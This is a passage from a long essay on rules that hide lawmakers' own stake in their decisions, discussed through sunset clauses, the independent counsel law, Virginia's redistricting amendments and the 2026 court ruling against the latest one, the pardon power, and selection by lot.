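The independent counsel law is a better test of whether requiring renewal can keep lawmakers from knowing their own stake in a law, because it could hurt either party. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him over Watergate. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that had a panel of judges appoint an outside prosecutor to investigate senior officials when the attorney general requested one. The law expired after five years unless Congress renewed it. Because presidential terms last four years, each time Congress considered the law, its decision would partly affect a president whom nobody could yet name.

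| Decision | President at the time | Months of the next five years left in his term | Months after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1978: passed | Carter (Democrat) | 27 | 33 |
| January 1983: renewed | Reagan (Republican) | 25 | 35 |
| December 1987: renewed | Reagan (Republican) | 13 | 47 |
| December 1992: lapsed | Bush (Republican) | 1 | 59 |
| June 1994: renewed | Clinton (Democrat) | 31 | 29 |
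| June 1999: lapsed | Clinton (Democrat) | 19 | 41 |

The Democrats who controlled Congress in 1978 could not be sure which party the law would affect most. It applied first to their own president, Jimmy Carter, and two of the earliest prosecutors investigated his aides. Republicans then held the White House for twelve years and faced most of the investigations. The best known was Lawrence Walsh's inquiry into the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua.

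In October 1992, before anyone knew who would win the presidential election, Congress went home without renewing the independent counsel law, and it lapsed that year. A witness later told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that Congress let it lapse "in outraged protest" against Walsh's alleged abuses. A Republican who thought only of his party's future should have wanted to keep the law in case Bill Clinton won, but those who opposed renewal seem to have judged it by what it had just done to them. The lapse could not protect anyone already under investigation, because the sunset clause (printed in the U.S. Code under *Termination of effect of chapter*) let prosecutors finish the cases they had.

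A Democratic Congress renewed the law in 1994, and Clinton signed it although he was already facing questions about Whitewater, a failed property investment. The judges then appointed Kenneth Starr, whose inquiry expanded from Whitewater to Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky and led to his impeachment. The inquiry had cost $40 million by March 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alternative Sought for Independent Counsel Law*. Seven of the twenty independent counsels named publicly in the law's 21 years investigated the Clinton administration, according to the Federalist Society's *The Independent Counsel* (1999).

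By then many Democrats had changed their minds. Senator Barbara Boxer apologised to her voters for supporting a law that gave one person "unlimited scope, unlimited time and an unlimited ability to hurt people", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Independent Counsel Law Faces Reform--Or Demise*. Attorney General Janet Reno, who had backed renewal in 1993, "reluctantly" opposed it in her *Statement of Janet Reno Attorney General Before the Committee on Governmental Affairs* (1999). Starr himself agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Starr to Oppose Prosecutor Law Renewal*. Four senators from both parties drafted a narrower version, but Congress did not pass it, and the law expired in June.

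The Federalist Society newsletter suggested that Congress did nothing because the law had now hurt both parties, which is probably most of the explanation. Neither party could count on using the law against the other because the outcome of the 2000 election was uncertain, but every earlier renewal had also covered an unknown president. By then, after two decades of experience, many members of both parties had come to think the law did both sides more harm than good. The sunset did not give them that impartiality, but it forced them to act on it, since a permanent law would have survived unless they could agree on a repeal.

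The expiry date also forced members of Congress to decide at an awkward time. George Gekas, who chaired a U.S. House hearing on the law, said members had planned to wait until Starr finished before considering renewal. A fixed date can fall during a scandal just as easily as in a quiet year when nobody knows whom the law will hurt next.

### The tax cuts of 2017

End dates in tax law were traditionally for minor provisions. *Sunsets in the Tax Code* (Orszag and Gale 2003) describes the 2001 tax cut, most of which was due to expire at the end of 2010, as a dramatic departure. *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* (Viswanathan 2007) argues that legislators use end dates to get round budget limits and pass what are really permanent laws. In December 2017 the Republicans, who controlled Congress and the presidency, did much the same when they cut the corporate tax rate permanently but most individual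 taxes only until the end of 2025. The end date helped the bill meet a Senate rule against adding to deficits in later years. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) predicted another crisis when the cuts ran out.

In 2017, members of Congress could see quite well which taxpayers would gain through 2025, and they could guess that any later Congress would hesitate to let taxes rise for most households. They could not know who would be in power in 2025, after two more presidential elections, or which party would have more bargaining power over renewal. A Democratic president could have threatened to veto a simple extension and asked for something in return.

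When Congress voted in July 2025, Republicans knew from the 2024 election that they would hold both houses until January 2027 and the presidency until January 2029. They made most of the individual tax cuts permanent by 51 votes to 50 in the Senate and 218 to 214 in the House, with no Democratic votes. The Senate also counted the extension as costing nothing because the cuts were already in force. Kysar had warned in 2011 that Congress could defeat the purpose of a sunset by treating temporary laws as permanent in its budget estimates.

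The 2025 law added new deductions for tips and overtime that expire at the end of 2028. Workers can claim them while Donald Trump is president, and the Congress elected in November 2026 must decide whether to extend them. In July 2025 members could not be sure which party would control that Congress, but they knew Trump would be the first to get political credit for the deductions.

### Decisions meant to last

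Rule-makers can usually see their own stake in a law more easily if it will soon expire, so they should find it harder to see when a decision is meant to last. Several delegates to the convention of 1787 made this point. George Mason, a rich Virginia planter, used his warning about the descendants of the rich to defend direct election of the House. Gouverneur Morris complained about delegates' attachment to their home states, and his own career showed that such ties could change. He had represented New York in the Continental Congress and now sat for Pennsylvania.

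Both arguments depend on people changing places quickly. Morris had moved from New York to Pennsylvania, but a delegate whose career depended on his state's legislature still had reason to fight for that state. Mason's argument also requires a man to care enough about his great-grandchildren to give up something now.

Some scholars apply the same reasoning to precedent, the practice of following earlier decisions. A judge who protects a left-wing protester today may have to protect a right-wing one later, so she should look for a rule she can accept in both cases. The law professor Neal Katyal similarly argues that Republican senators trying Clinton after his impeachment would moderate their reading of the Constitution, because Democrats might one day use the same reading to try a Republican.

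Vermeule thinks that decision-makers can escape this restraint in two ways. A court can confine its ruling to the facts before it, so that the ruling is permanent but governs no other case. The Supreme Court did this in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which stopped a recount in Florida and made George W. Bush president. The majority held that the recount treated voters unequally, but said that its reasoning was "limited to the present circumstances". The justices could therefore accept the argument without asking which party it would help next time. Vermeule adds that a broader ruling might not have restrained them much either, because a justice might gladly win a presidential election even if it meant losing some lesser ones. The limit did not hold completely. In 2011 a federal appeals court relied on *Bush v. Gore* in a lawsuit over ballots brought by the Democratic candidate for a county judgeship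 in Ohio.

The other escape comes later, when people who dislike a precedent overrule it or find a reason it does not apply. Courts are right not to follow precedent absolutely, since later judges know more about how a rule has worked. But outsiders struggle to tell an honest revision from a convenient one. The first decision-makers can foresee this. Vermeule argues that if Republicans expect Democrats to explain away any moderate precedent, holding back now is merely "unilateral disarmament".

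Senators' votes since then give Katyal little support. Democrats voted unanimously to acquit Clinton in 1999 and to convict Trump in 2020, and nearly all Republicans voted the other way both times. The charges were very different, so a senator could have voted both ways in good faith, but the totals show little sign that senators feared setting a precedent.

Durability can still help support generality. Suppose legislators must write general laws and want to help a friend. They could pass a general law that suits him this year and repeal it once he has benefited. If repeal is difficult, they have to accept that the law will keep applying to everyone else who qualifies.

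### When a longer horizon makes people fight harder

The political scientist James Fearon gave a different reason to doubt that permanence makes people impartial. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he studied agreements between countries, such as arms control treaties, which need both sides' consent and have no court to enforce them. A long future makes such agreements easier to keep. Suppose a country would gain 10 by cheating once but lose an agreement worth 3 a year. It will cheat if it expects the agreement to last two more years, but not if it expects twenty more.

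Fearon argues that the same long future makes the agreement harder to reach. Usually several deals are possible, each better for one side, and each side may hold out, hoping the other gives way. Suppose a country loses 5 by holding out for another year, and its preferred terms are worth 2 a year more to it than its rival's. Over a two-year agreement, the better terms are worth only 4 more, so it should settle at once. Over a twenty-year agreement they are worth 40 more, so it should hold out if it sees more than a one in eight chance that the other side will give way within the year.

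Short agreements have the opposite fault, because the parties must keep renegotiating them. Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, so that no generation could bind the next. James Madison replied that as each expiry approached, "the most violent struggles" would break out over what should replace the old laws.

Whether Fearon's effect outweighs the veil depends mainly on how long people can predict which terms will favour them. For the patient party in the worked model, a permanent tilted rule is worth about four times its first year's advantage if the parties have a 10% chance of swapping places each year, about fourteen times if the chance is 1%, and twenty times if they never swap. When power changes hands often, making a rule permanent adds little to what each side is fighting for, while the shared gain keeps growing. When positions are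 fixed, each side still knows whom a permanent rule will favour, so permanence only gives them more to fight over. Fearon's effect should also be stronger where each side can block a deal, as in a treaty or a constitutional convention, than where a majority can decide alone.

Representation in the Senate met both conditions. Delegates from small states knew that their states would probably stay small, and they could threaten to walk out. On this question, delegates seem to have cared a great deal about the distant future, although Vermeule attributes the hard bargaining of 1787 to their caring too little about it. The small states had already won equal votes in the Senate in July, but in the last days of the convention they wanted a guarantee that no later amendment could take away a state's equal vote without its consent. Such a guarantee would have been of little use to impatient people.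 Gouverneur Morris proposed it after hearing the small states' complaints, and the convention accepted it without debate.

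## What happens when winners and losers become known: redistricting in Virginia

A veil rule needs protection against later amendment even more than the small states' equal vote did, because it must still hold after its losers learn who they are. Virginia recently tested this, first with a rule that took the drawing of election maps away from the legislature and then with an attempt to suspend it.

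Kelsey (2026), writing for Virginia's Supreme Court in *Scott v. McDougle*, explains how the state amends its constitution. A majority of all members of each house must approve the amendment, and a majority must approve it again at the first regular session after the next general election for the lower house, the House of Delegates. Voters then decide in a referendum. Unlike members of Congress under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, Virginia's legislators vote a second time after the election, when they know who won.

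### A commission agreed before an election

Virginia's legislature used to redraw the state's electoral districts every ten years, after the census, and the majority party usually drew them to its own advantage. In February 2019 nobody could be sure which party would control the maps after the 2020 census. Republicans held the House by 51 seats to 49 and the Senate by 21 to 19, and every seat in both was up for election that November. During this uncertainty, both parties moved towards having a commission of eight legislators and eight citizens draw the maps, according to *Top Virginia House Democrats flip-flopped on redistricting*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Fiske, 2020). If the commission could not agree on a map, the state's Supreme Court would draw one.

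Democrats won both houses in November, and the legislature then voted on the same text a second time. Ballotpedia's *Virginia Question 1, Redistricting Commission Amendment (2020)* gives the roll calls by party.

| Vote on the commission | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| House, February 2019 | 33 for, 14 against | 50 for, 1 against |
| Senate, February 2019 | 19 for, 0 against | 21 for, 0 against |
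| *Democrats win both houses, November 2019* | | |
| Senate, February 2020 | 19 for, 2 against | 19 for, 0 against |
| House, March 2020 | 9 for, 46 against | 45 for, 0 against |

Twenty-four of the 33 House Democrats who had supported the commission in 2019 now opposed it, including the new speaker, Eileen Filler-Corn, and the new majority leader, Charniele Herring. Herring said she had not had time to read the final version in 2019. The leaders also argued that the amendment did not guarantee minority groups a place on the commission, and that a court made up mostly of Republican appointees might favour Republicans.

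The objection about race predated the Democrats' win. Many members of the Legislative Black Caucus had voted against the commission in 2019, when their party was in the minority. But the 24 who switched had already accepted the same wording. Some of them also backed a substitute by Marcus Simon, a Democratic delegate, for a more representative commission. Simon acknowledged that it would restart the amendment process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Virginia House passes redistricting amendment despite Democratic leadership disapproval*. The next House election was in November 2021, so Simon's commission could not have existed before 2022, and the Democrats would have drawn the maps for the decade themselves.

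Self-interest does not explain why 19 of the 21 Democrats in the Senate still voted for the commission, even though their party had just won control there too. Their majority was narrower than the one in the House, so they may have cared more about protecting themselves in case they lost it. They may also have thought the commission was right.

The Republicans' support in 2019 is weaker evidence for a veil than it looks. They had lost 15 House seats at the previous election and had not won a statewide race since 2009, and a party that expects to lose power has a selfish reason to take control of redistricting away from whoever holds power. The Democrats' votes that year are stronger evidence, since a party confident of winning in November would have had little selfish reason to give up that control.

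If all legislators voted for their party's advantage, no even-handed redistricting rule could pass under Virginia's procedure, because the party that wins the election also controls the second vote. The commission amendment passed because the Republicans now needed it and the Democrats were not united. Democratic leaders could have blocked it if five or fewer of their 55 House members had defected, but nine did. In November 2020, almost 66% of voters approved the amendment.

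The commission deadlocked in 2021, so the Supreme Court of Virginia drew the maps, and its decision was unanimous. Kelsey notes that the Princeton Gerrymandering Project, which grades maps for fairness, gave them an A overall and found no partisan advantage. The fear that the court would favour Republicans proved wrong, and Democrats went on to hold six of Virginia's eleven seats in the US House of Representatives.

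### An attempt to suspend the commission

In 2025 President Trump urged Republicans in Texas to redraw the state's congressional districts before the 2026 midterm elections, and several Republican and Democratic states followed. Virginia's Democrats, who again controlled both houses, proposed an amendment that would let the legislature redraw the state's congressional districts until 2030 if other states had redrawn theirs in mid-decade. The commission would take over again after the 2030 census.

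Democrats first passed the amendment on 31 October 2025, four days before the election for the House of Delegates. They gained 13 seats in that election, and also won the governorship. According to Ballotpedia (2026), the House passed the amendment again by 62 votes to 33 on 14 January 2026, and the Senate by 21 to 18 two days later, with only Democrats voting for it and only Republicans against. The legislature then adopted a map that would probably have given Democrats ten of the eleven seats. On 21 April, 51.7% of voters approved the amendment, on a ballot that asked whether they wanted to "restore fairness" in the coming elections.

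The condition about other states was a conditional trigger, but other states had already met it, so it hid nothing. The Virginia Department of Elections' *Proposed Amendment for April 2026 Special Election* told voters that the legislature would gain the power "since other states have done so". The same condition would have been a veil rule if legislators had written it into the 2019 amendment, because nobody could have known then which states would redraw their maps, or which party would be in power in Virginia when they did.

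The end date worked like the one in the Sedition Act. Without it, a legislature whose makeup nobody could predict might have drawn the maps after the 2030 census. The end date also made the amendment more modest, which may have appealed to voters.

### When does an election begin?

Virginia's Supreme Court struck the amendment down on 8 May 2026 by four votes to three. Early voting for the House of Delegates had begun on 19 September 2025, and about 1.3 million people, roughly 40% of the eventual total, had voted by the time the legislature first passed the amendment. The majority held that an election includes the whole period in which people cast ballots, so the legislature had acted during the election, not before it, and the referendum had no effect.

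Kelsey based this partly on the purposes of the intervening election, which lets people choose delegates who will support or oppose the amendment at the second vote, and slows down changes to the constitution. Neither purpose is to keep legislators from knowing what they stand to gain or lose. The state's lawyers replied that people who voted early had given up their chance to respond to later events. But the lawyers could not name any amendment, among the 63 sent to voters since 1971, that the legislature had first passed after voting began.

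Chief Justice Powell argued for the three dissenters that an election happens on one day. A state statute defines a general election as one held on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, and legislators first adopted that definition in 1970, while they were debating the present constitution. Another statute says early voting starts 45 days "prior to" an election, so it can hardly be part of one. Powell also cited a clause that protects voters from having to attend court during an election, and argued that if elections last 45 days, the clause would disrupt trials for at least 90 days a year, counting primaries. The majority answered that "election" can mean different things in different clauses, and that an early voting law from 2019 could not change the meaning of a phrase that dates from 1870.

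The dissent's rule is easier to apply, but the majority's fits the purpose better, because someone who voted in September could not punish a delegate for a vote in October. Even so, the majority's rule gives voters little protection. The legislature could pass an amendment the day before early voting starts, leaving the first voters one night to learn of it. Virginia's earlier constitutions required the state to publish an amendment three months before the election. The legislature dropped that rule when it drafted the 1971 constitution, although a statute still required court clerks to post amendments three months ahead. The trial judge found that the state had broken this statute too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Virginia voters approve redistricting plan that could boost Democrats’ seats in Congress* (2026). The Supreme Court did not decide the point, and the dissenters thought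 the statute could not invalidate an amendment.

The judges also knew whom their ruling would affect. The state had insisted that they wait until after the referendum, and by then everyone knew which party each possible ruling would help and by roughly how many seats. This does not show that any judge voted to help a party, but a ruling on when elections begin would have been easier to trust in a year when no amendment depended on it.

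A week later the US Supreme Court refused to restore the new map, in an unsigned order without reasons (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court denies Democrats’ bid to revive Virginia gerrymander*, 2026), so Virginia used the 2021 map in November. Democrats won about 60% of the vote and gained two seats, giving them eight of the eleven (Coleman, *Notes on the State of Virginia*, 2026). They also won control of the US House by flipping more than 40 seats across the country (CBS News, *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats*, 2026), so the two further seats they had hoped for in Virginia would not have changed which party controlled the House.

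The losing side may not have accepted the ruling. Axios' *Supreme Court kills Virginia redistricting push* (2026) links to a report that Virginia Democrats discussed overhauling the court. Key lawmakers have not ruled out another attempt at new maps, according to Political Wire's *Virginia Democrats Won’t Rule Out New Maps* (2026). A new amendment would have to pass before the House election of November 2027 and again in 2028.

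### A delay of four days

When an amendment gives power to whoever wins the intervening election, legislators can be quite unsure which party it will help. Suppose the winner will be able to draw a map worth four seats to its side, and the ruling party thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Its average gain is only 0.8 seats, because it also has a 40% chance of losing four. If it waits until it is 95% sure of winning, the average gain rises to 3.6. The constitution sets no minimum time between the first vote and the election, so a majority can wait for the polls and hold the first vote only if they are favorable.

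In 2019 legislators voted more than eight months before an election for both houses, but in 2025 they voted four days before an election for the House alone. If Republicans had won the House, they could have rejected the amendment, but they could not have used it to draw their own map without the Senate. Democrats therefore risked losing their chance of four more seats, but not the seats they already had.

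Circumstances partly determined the date. The contest over maps began only in 2025, and if Democrats had waited until after the November election, the amendment could not have taken effect until 2028. A longer minimum delay would have stopped them from responding to Texas in time for the midterms. Whether that is a reason for or against such a delay depends on whether their response was justified.

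### Retaliation or a lifted veil?

Defenders of the amendment said it was a response to what Republicans had done elsewhere. Don Scott, the Democratic speaker of Virginia's House, said voters had "leveled the playing field for the entire country". On this account, Democrats abandoned the commission because keeping to a fair rule at home put them at a greater disadvantage once other states had dropped theirs, not because they had learned that the commission lost them seats.

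The timing supports them. Democrats had controlled both houses since January 2024 and could have worked out early on how many seats a map of their own could gain them, but they did not vote to suspend the commission until other states had started redrawing their maps. The size of the response also fits. In April 2026 Republicans hoped to gain up to nine seats from new maps in four states, and Democrats up to six from California and Utah, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Four more seats in Virginia would have raised the Democrats' possible gain to ten, against the Republicans' nine.

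According to Ballotpedia's *Virginia voters to decide constitutional amendment allowing legislative congressional redistricting* (2026), the amendment required only that other states had redrawn their maps before Virginia could redraw its own. It applied regardless of which party those maps had helped, and it did not limit Virginia's response to the damage done. A clause written purely for retaliation could have included both restrictions. Retaliation also did not settle the contest. By early May, Florida's governor had unveiled a map with four more seats that favoured Republicans, according to JURIST's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down voter-approved partisan redistricting amendment* (2026).

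Retaliation better explains why Democrats acted in 2025, but it cannot explain the House vote of March 2020, when no other state had provoked them and 24 of them switched their votes after winning an election. In 2019 they had been uncertain who would control Virginia. That veil could not make either party impartial about how the commission might one day affect a national contest, because neither had thought of that problem.

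### Agreements that end when the parties learn too much

The House Democrats of 2020 behaved much as a formal model predicts. In *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025) study agreements that two parties make without knowing which of them the agreement favours. Either party can leave at any time without penalty, and each then earns a steady amount s a year. While the agreement lasts, the favoured party wins an average of λ disputes a year, each worth h, and the other party wins none. Let p be the probability that both parties assign to the first party being favoured.

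In the simplest case, the first party stays if its expected winnings, pλh, are at least s. The second stays if (1 − p)λh is at least s. So the agreement lasts only while

s/(λh) ≤ p ≤ 1 − s/(λh)

If s is 2, h is 10 and λ is 1, each party stays as long as it thinks it has at least a 20% chance of being favoured. The first judgment ends the agreement. Only the favoured party can win a judgment, so the other party learns that it will never win and leaves. The first judgment comes after a year on average.

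Slower judgments make the agreement last longer but also make it harder to start. If λ falls to 0.5, the first judgment takes two years on average, but each party will join only if it has at least a 40% chance of being favoured. Bowen and colleagues find that if outsiders benefit enough from the agreement, judgments should be as slow as possible without deterring the parties from joining. Their main example is the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which the United States disabled in 2019 after repeatedly losing cases there. Consumers elsewhere benefit from the lower tariffs that such agreements sustain, even when an industry loses its case.

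An agreement can also end without any judgment. Suppose the first party would win one dispute a year if it were favoured, while the second would win one every two years if it were. A long silence is then evidence that the first party is not favoured, since it would probably have won a dispute by now if it were. With the same s and h, and even odds at the start, the first party leaves after about 2.8 years without a judgment.

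This is discouraging for veil rules, because a rule about maps or pay is supposed to keep working after people learn whom it hurts. But Virginia differs from the model, in which the favoured party stays favoured permanently and the loser has no reason to keep to the agreement. Virginia's parties take turns in power, so a party that would gain from drawing this decade's maps may need protection from the other party's maps in the next. The parties also cannot leave the agreement freely. After voters put the commission into the constitution, Democrats needed two legislative votes, an election and a referendum to remove it, and they failed because they rushed the first step. Ordinary statutes and company policies are closer to the model because they are easier to change. Legislatures can postpone AI laws before they take effect, and Anthropic could revise its own safety policy.

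Virginia's experience suggests that safeguards against later repeal, which Porat and Yadlin recommend for deferred agreements, can do harm if they apply at the wrong stage. A rule requiring two-thirds of each house at both votes on a constitutional amendment would have stopped the 2025 amendment, which passed on party lines. But it would also have blocked the commission, which got only 54 of 100 votes in the House once the election had shown who would lose by it.

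A better rule would require a two-thirds majority at the first vote, held at least six months before the election, and a simple majority at the second. The amendment creating the commission would have passed, since it won 83 votes in the House and all 40 in the Senate in February 2019. The amendment to suspend the commission would have failed at the first vote, because Democrats had only 51 House seats in October 2025. The drawback is that a minority that already knows it will lose from a reform could block it at the first vote, however good the reform is.

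## Why constitutions use these devices sparingly

Most of the devices described so far, including Virginia's intervening election, restrain legislators. Vermeule finds the same pattern in the US Constitution, where several veil rules bind Congress but hardly any bind the president acting alone. The courts face only a weak limit on applying surprising new readings of criminal statutes to past conduct.

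The pardon power, for example, lets presidents grant clemency knowing exactly whom they are helping. In December 2024 President Biden pardoned his son Hunter. Seven weeks later President Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over his supporters' attack on the Capitol.

A veil rule could require pardons to be general and to cover only future offences. Vermeule points out that they would then resemble the English crown's old claim to waive laws in advance, which sounds more dangerous than the existing pardon power. It is easier to imagine veils that require prosecutors to follow published guidelines with the force of law, or that let courts answer legal questions before any real litigant raises them.

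The imbalance depends partly on how one counts. Vermeule treats the ban on changing a president's pay mid-term as a limit on Congress, because only a statute can set that pay. Ordinary statutes also supply some of the missing limits. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make retroactive rules, but neither affects pardons.

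### Judges have other safeguards

One explanation is that veil rules are unnecessary where something else already keeps officials impartial. Federal judges, for example, serve for life, generally follow precedent and may not discuss a case privately with one side.

That is a plausible account of the courts, but it doesn't fit the president, who answers to the same parties and interest groups as Congress and has none of a judge's protections. A defender could use James Madison's argument that people behave worse in a group because each takes only a fraction of the blame. By that reasoning, a president should behave better because he takes all of it. Vermeule replies that Congress also has safeguards, including two chambers and long Senate terms. If those don't make veil rules unnecessary, it is hard to see why one person's reputation should. Reputation is also a weak restraint on a president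 who won't face the voters again, and neither Biden nor Trump expected to face them again when they granted those pardons.

### Hiding a stake also hides information

Another explanation is that keeping rule-makers ignorant makes their decisions worse as well as fairer. For example, a regulator who has never worked in an industry has no friends there to favor, but also understands it less well than a former insider would.

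Suppose an official must repeatedly choose the better of two bidders for a contract. If she can see their names, she chooses correctly unless a friend is bidding. She then picks the friend, who is the worse bidder half the time. If friends bid in 20% of contests, she gets 10% of all contests wrong. If a rule hides the names, she cannot check anyone's record and gets 15% wrong, so the rule does more harm than good. It would be worth having if friends bid in 40% of contests, because she would get 20% wrong without it.

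Vermeule's imagined ten-year delay on all legislation is an extreme case of the same trade-off. Under that rule, the Covid-19 relief that Congress passed in March 2020 would start in March 2030. Members voting on it would have had little idea which party would get the credit or whether anyone would still need the money.

Vermeule accepts this trade-off but thinks it is too general to explain the Constitution. Nobody has measured how much bias or information a veil would remove from Congress or the presidency. If the president faced many veil rules and Congress none, one could say just as confidently that information mattered more in Congress. The explanation would be more useful if somebody could estimate the harm from bias and the harm from lost information separately, as in the contract example, before looking at which branch has the rules.

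Urgency is a more specific reason not to delay a constitution. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) recommends that a new constitution take effect only some time after its adoption, to weaken short-term and partisan motives. But Elster adds that countries can rarely wait, because they almost always write constitutions in a crisis, such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the collapse of a regime. France adopted its 1958 constitution under the threat of a military rebellion. Charles de Gaulle, who imposed it, became the first president under it a few months later.

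Sweden is an exception. It replaced its constitution in 1974 after almost two decades of calm preparation. Usually, though, people feel too little pressure to agree when times are calm. Elster cites Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where attempts at constitutional change stalled. Jackson, in *What's in a name?*, adds that a country emerging from conflict is unlikely to produce a lasting constitution in one attempt. It could adopt a temporary one first, as South Africa did in 1993 before completing the permanent version in 1996. That gives the drafters more time, but they may know even more about their own prospects when they write the permanent version.

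Elster's point explains why constitutions take effect immediately better than why they contain so few veil rules. Drafters in a hurry can still write a clause that delays their successors' pay rises, since it requires no sacrifice from them during the crisis.

### Neutral officials may do less

Vermeule prefers a third explanation, that people do less when they have less to gain. The Framers of the Constitution thought self-interest moved people far more reliably than impartial reason did. A veil rule that removes the selfish motive may therefore leave an official fair but idle. In the worked model, a ten-year delay similarly made an impatient party fair but left it with almost no reason to pass anything.

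If so, drafters would put veil rules on the branch they wanted to slow down. Many of the Framers thought state legislatures had been far too active in the 1780s, rewriting debts and property rights whenever a new faction took over. Madison defended the bans on attainders and ex post facto laws in *The Federalist* partly because Americans were tired of "fluctuating policy". He thought constant change did harm regardless of the laws' content.

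The Framers had the opposite worry about the executive, that it would do too little. In the convention debate collected in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 2, Section 1, Clause 1*, James Wilson wanted a single president because one person would act with the most energy and speed. Alexander Hamilton later argued that a president should have a personal interest in the office, since that would make him govern actively and resist Congress. On this reading, the Constitution accepts some self-serving decisions by presidents so that they get more done.

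Not everyone at the convention wanted an energetic executive. Edmund Randolph of Virginia called a single president "the foetus of monarchy". But Wilson's side won, so the explanation fits the text the convention adopted. It fits the courts less well, because judges in 1787 had to wait for people to bring cases and could do little to make themselves busier. Vermeule suggests that the Framers did not clearly distinguish judges from the executive, because they had English royal courts in mind. Life tenure seems a simpler explanation for the courts, and one theory need not cover both branches.

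The delay on congressional pay is also an awkward example. It became part of the Constitution only in 1992, so it cannot show much about the balance the Framers struck. And it is hard to see how making members wait for a raise would stop them from passing too many laws about debt.

After Pennsylvania banned special laws, the total number of laws its legislature passed fell sharply. The ban made most special laws illegal, so the fall does not show that legislators had become less motivated. By 1879 they were passing more general laws than before, which suggests that they had turned to the work still open to them. A veil rule may redirect officials more than it makes them idle, if they have other work to do.

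### Why not draw lots?

A lottery is the most direct way to make someone uncertain about the future, and American courts routinely use lotteries to choose potential jurors and panels of judges. *Taming Chance* (Elster 1987) gives several reasons for choosing jurors this way. The one closest to a veil is that nobody can bribe or threaten a juror without knowing who will serve. Athens went further and began assigning panels of jurors to courts by lot each morning, apparently after trouble with corrupt juries.

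A court can make it hard to predict which judge will hear a case without using a true lottery. In one Norwegian court that Elster describes, each of three judges is assigned several digits from 0 to 9 and takes the cases whose numbers end in one of them. In the American South, a federal appeals judge claimed that colleagues were choosing panels to favour civil rights plaintiffs. The claim had little substance, but the court responded by separating the assignment of judges from the scheduling of cases, so that nobody could match particular judges to particular cases.

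The convention of 1787 considered a lottery for choosing the president. Madison recorded in *Tuesday, July 24* that Wilson suggested drawing up to fifteen members of the national legislature by lot and having them elect the president immediately, without separating. A candidate could not win over the electors in advance, because nobody would know who they were. Gouverneur Morris thought the idea deserved consideration and said it would be better to leave the choice to chance than to intrigue.

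Elbridge Gerry objected that the lot might fall on unworthy men, who would choose an unworthy president. Rufus King worried that most of the electors might come from one state, and added that "we ought to be governed by reason, not by chance." Morris answered that the odds against such a majority were almost infinite. He was roughly right. The first Congress was to have 91 members, 12 of them from Virginia, the largest state, so the chance of drawing at least eight Virginians among fifteen electors would have been about 1 in 37,000.

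Wilson said he still preferred election by the people, and the convention postponed his proposal without dissent. Cole (2016), in *An element of chance*, struggles to see why Wilson thought this plan would do better than a simple choice by the legislature. The plan's advantage was probably that members could not sell votes they did not yet know they would have.

Vermeule doubts that the Framers overlooked lotteries, since some of them must have known about their use in Greece and Rome. He turns instead to Elster, who thinks people dislike admitting that reasoning cannot settle a question. They want to decide directly on the basis of a reason, even when there are good reasons to leave the decision to chance, and may keep looking for one after the search has stopped being worthwhile. King's remark fits this explanation well, as does the history of English juries. In 1665 a court allowed juries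 to settle disagreements by casting lots, but another decision ended the practice eleven years later, and by the eighteenth century it was a serious offence.

But Elster's explanation does not distinguish Wilson's plan from an ordinary jury, because in both, chance picks the people who decide and those people then use their reason. Gerry's objection explains the difference better. One bad draw does limited harm in a court system, which draws thousands of juries and usually lets lawyers reject some of the jurors, but it could do more harm in choosing a president, because a country has only one at a time.

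The first U.S. senators accepted a lottery for the length of their first terms, where a bad draw could do little damage. The Constitution required three classes of senator, with first terms of two, four and six years, but did not say how to fill them. According to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about a New Congress*, the Senate divided its members into three groups on 15 May 1789, keeping the two senators from each state apart, and then drew lots to decide which group got which term. Whoever arranged the groups could not give friends the longest terms, because nobody knew which group would get them. All the senators had already won their seats, and none had a better claim than the others to six years. Senators from new states still draw lots for their classes.

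Florence used lotteries for much more powerful offices. In the later fourteenth century, a committee of 144 voted on thousands of candidates and put the approved names in bags. Every two months officials drew a new city government from the bags. No faction could bribe the next government, because nobody knew who would be in it. In the early fifteenth century, the historian Leonardo Bruni agreed that the system had reduced fighting over elections. But he complained that it put unworthy people in office and removed the motive for prudent conduct, since a good reputation no longer helped anyone win. Vermeule describes the same trade-off between neutrality and effort. Florence later filled nearly half the government from separate bags of names that the city's leading families had carefully selected.

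Elster also suggests redrawing electoral districts at random, within limits on their shape, whenever their populations become too unequal. Legislators would not know which map they would get, but they might still know which party the average map would favour, for instance because one party's voters are concentrated in cities. The lottery would therefore prevent the worst manipulation without making the parties indifferent to the rule.

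### Would the pattern hold elsewhere?

Vermeule offers an interpretation of one text, the Constitution, that makes sense of where its veil rules appear. He says explicitly that it is not a hypothesis about what caused them to be there. He also makes no claim about how to design a new constitution, and he leaves comparison with other countries for later work.

If his account is right, drafters who feared an overactive executive, perhaps because they had just escaped a dictatorship, will have put veil rules on it, while those who feared a feeble legislature will have left it free of them. A proper test would count the veil rules on each branch in many constitutions and compare the counts with records of what the drafters feared. The account would look much weaker if legislatures got most of the rules whatever the drafters feared, because that would suggest that requirements such as generality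 simply suit bodies whose job is to write general rules.

A few cases suggest how such a test might go. Germany's Basic Law guarantees everyone their "lawful judge", which means that courts must settle in advance, by general criteria, which judges will hear which cases. In 1997 the Constitutional Court extended this to the choice of judges within a larger panel. German judges also have secure tenure, so the drafters evidently did not think tenure made a veil unnecessary. Escape from dictatorship does not fully explain the rule either, because the Weimar constitution of 1919 already contained the guarantee. But the rule sacrifices very little information or effort, since a judge can work just as hard on a case that nobody picked for her.

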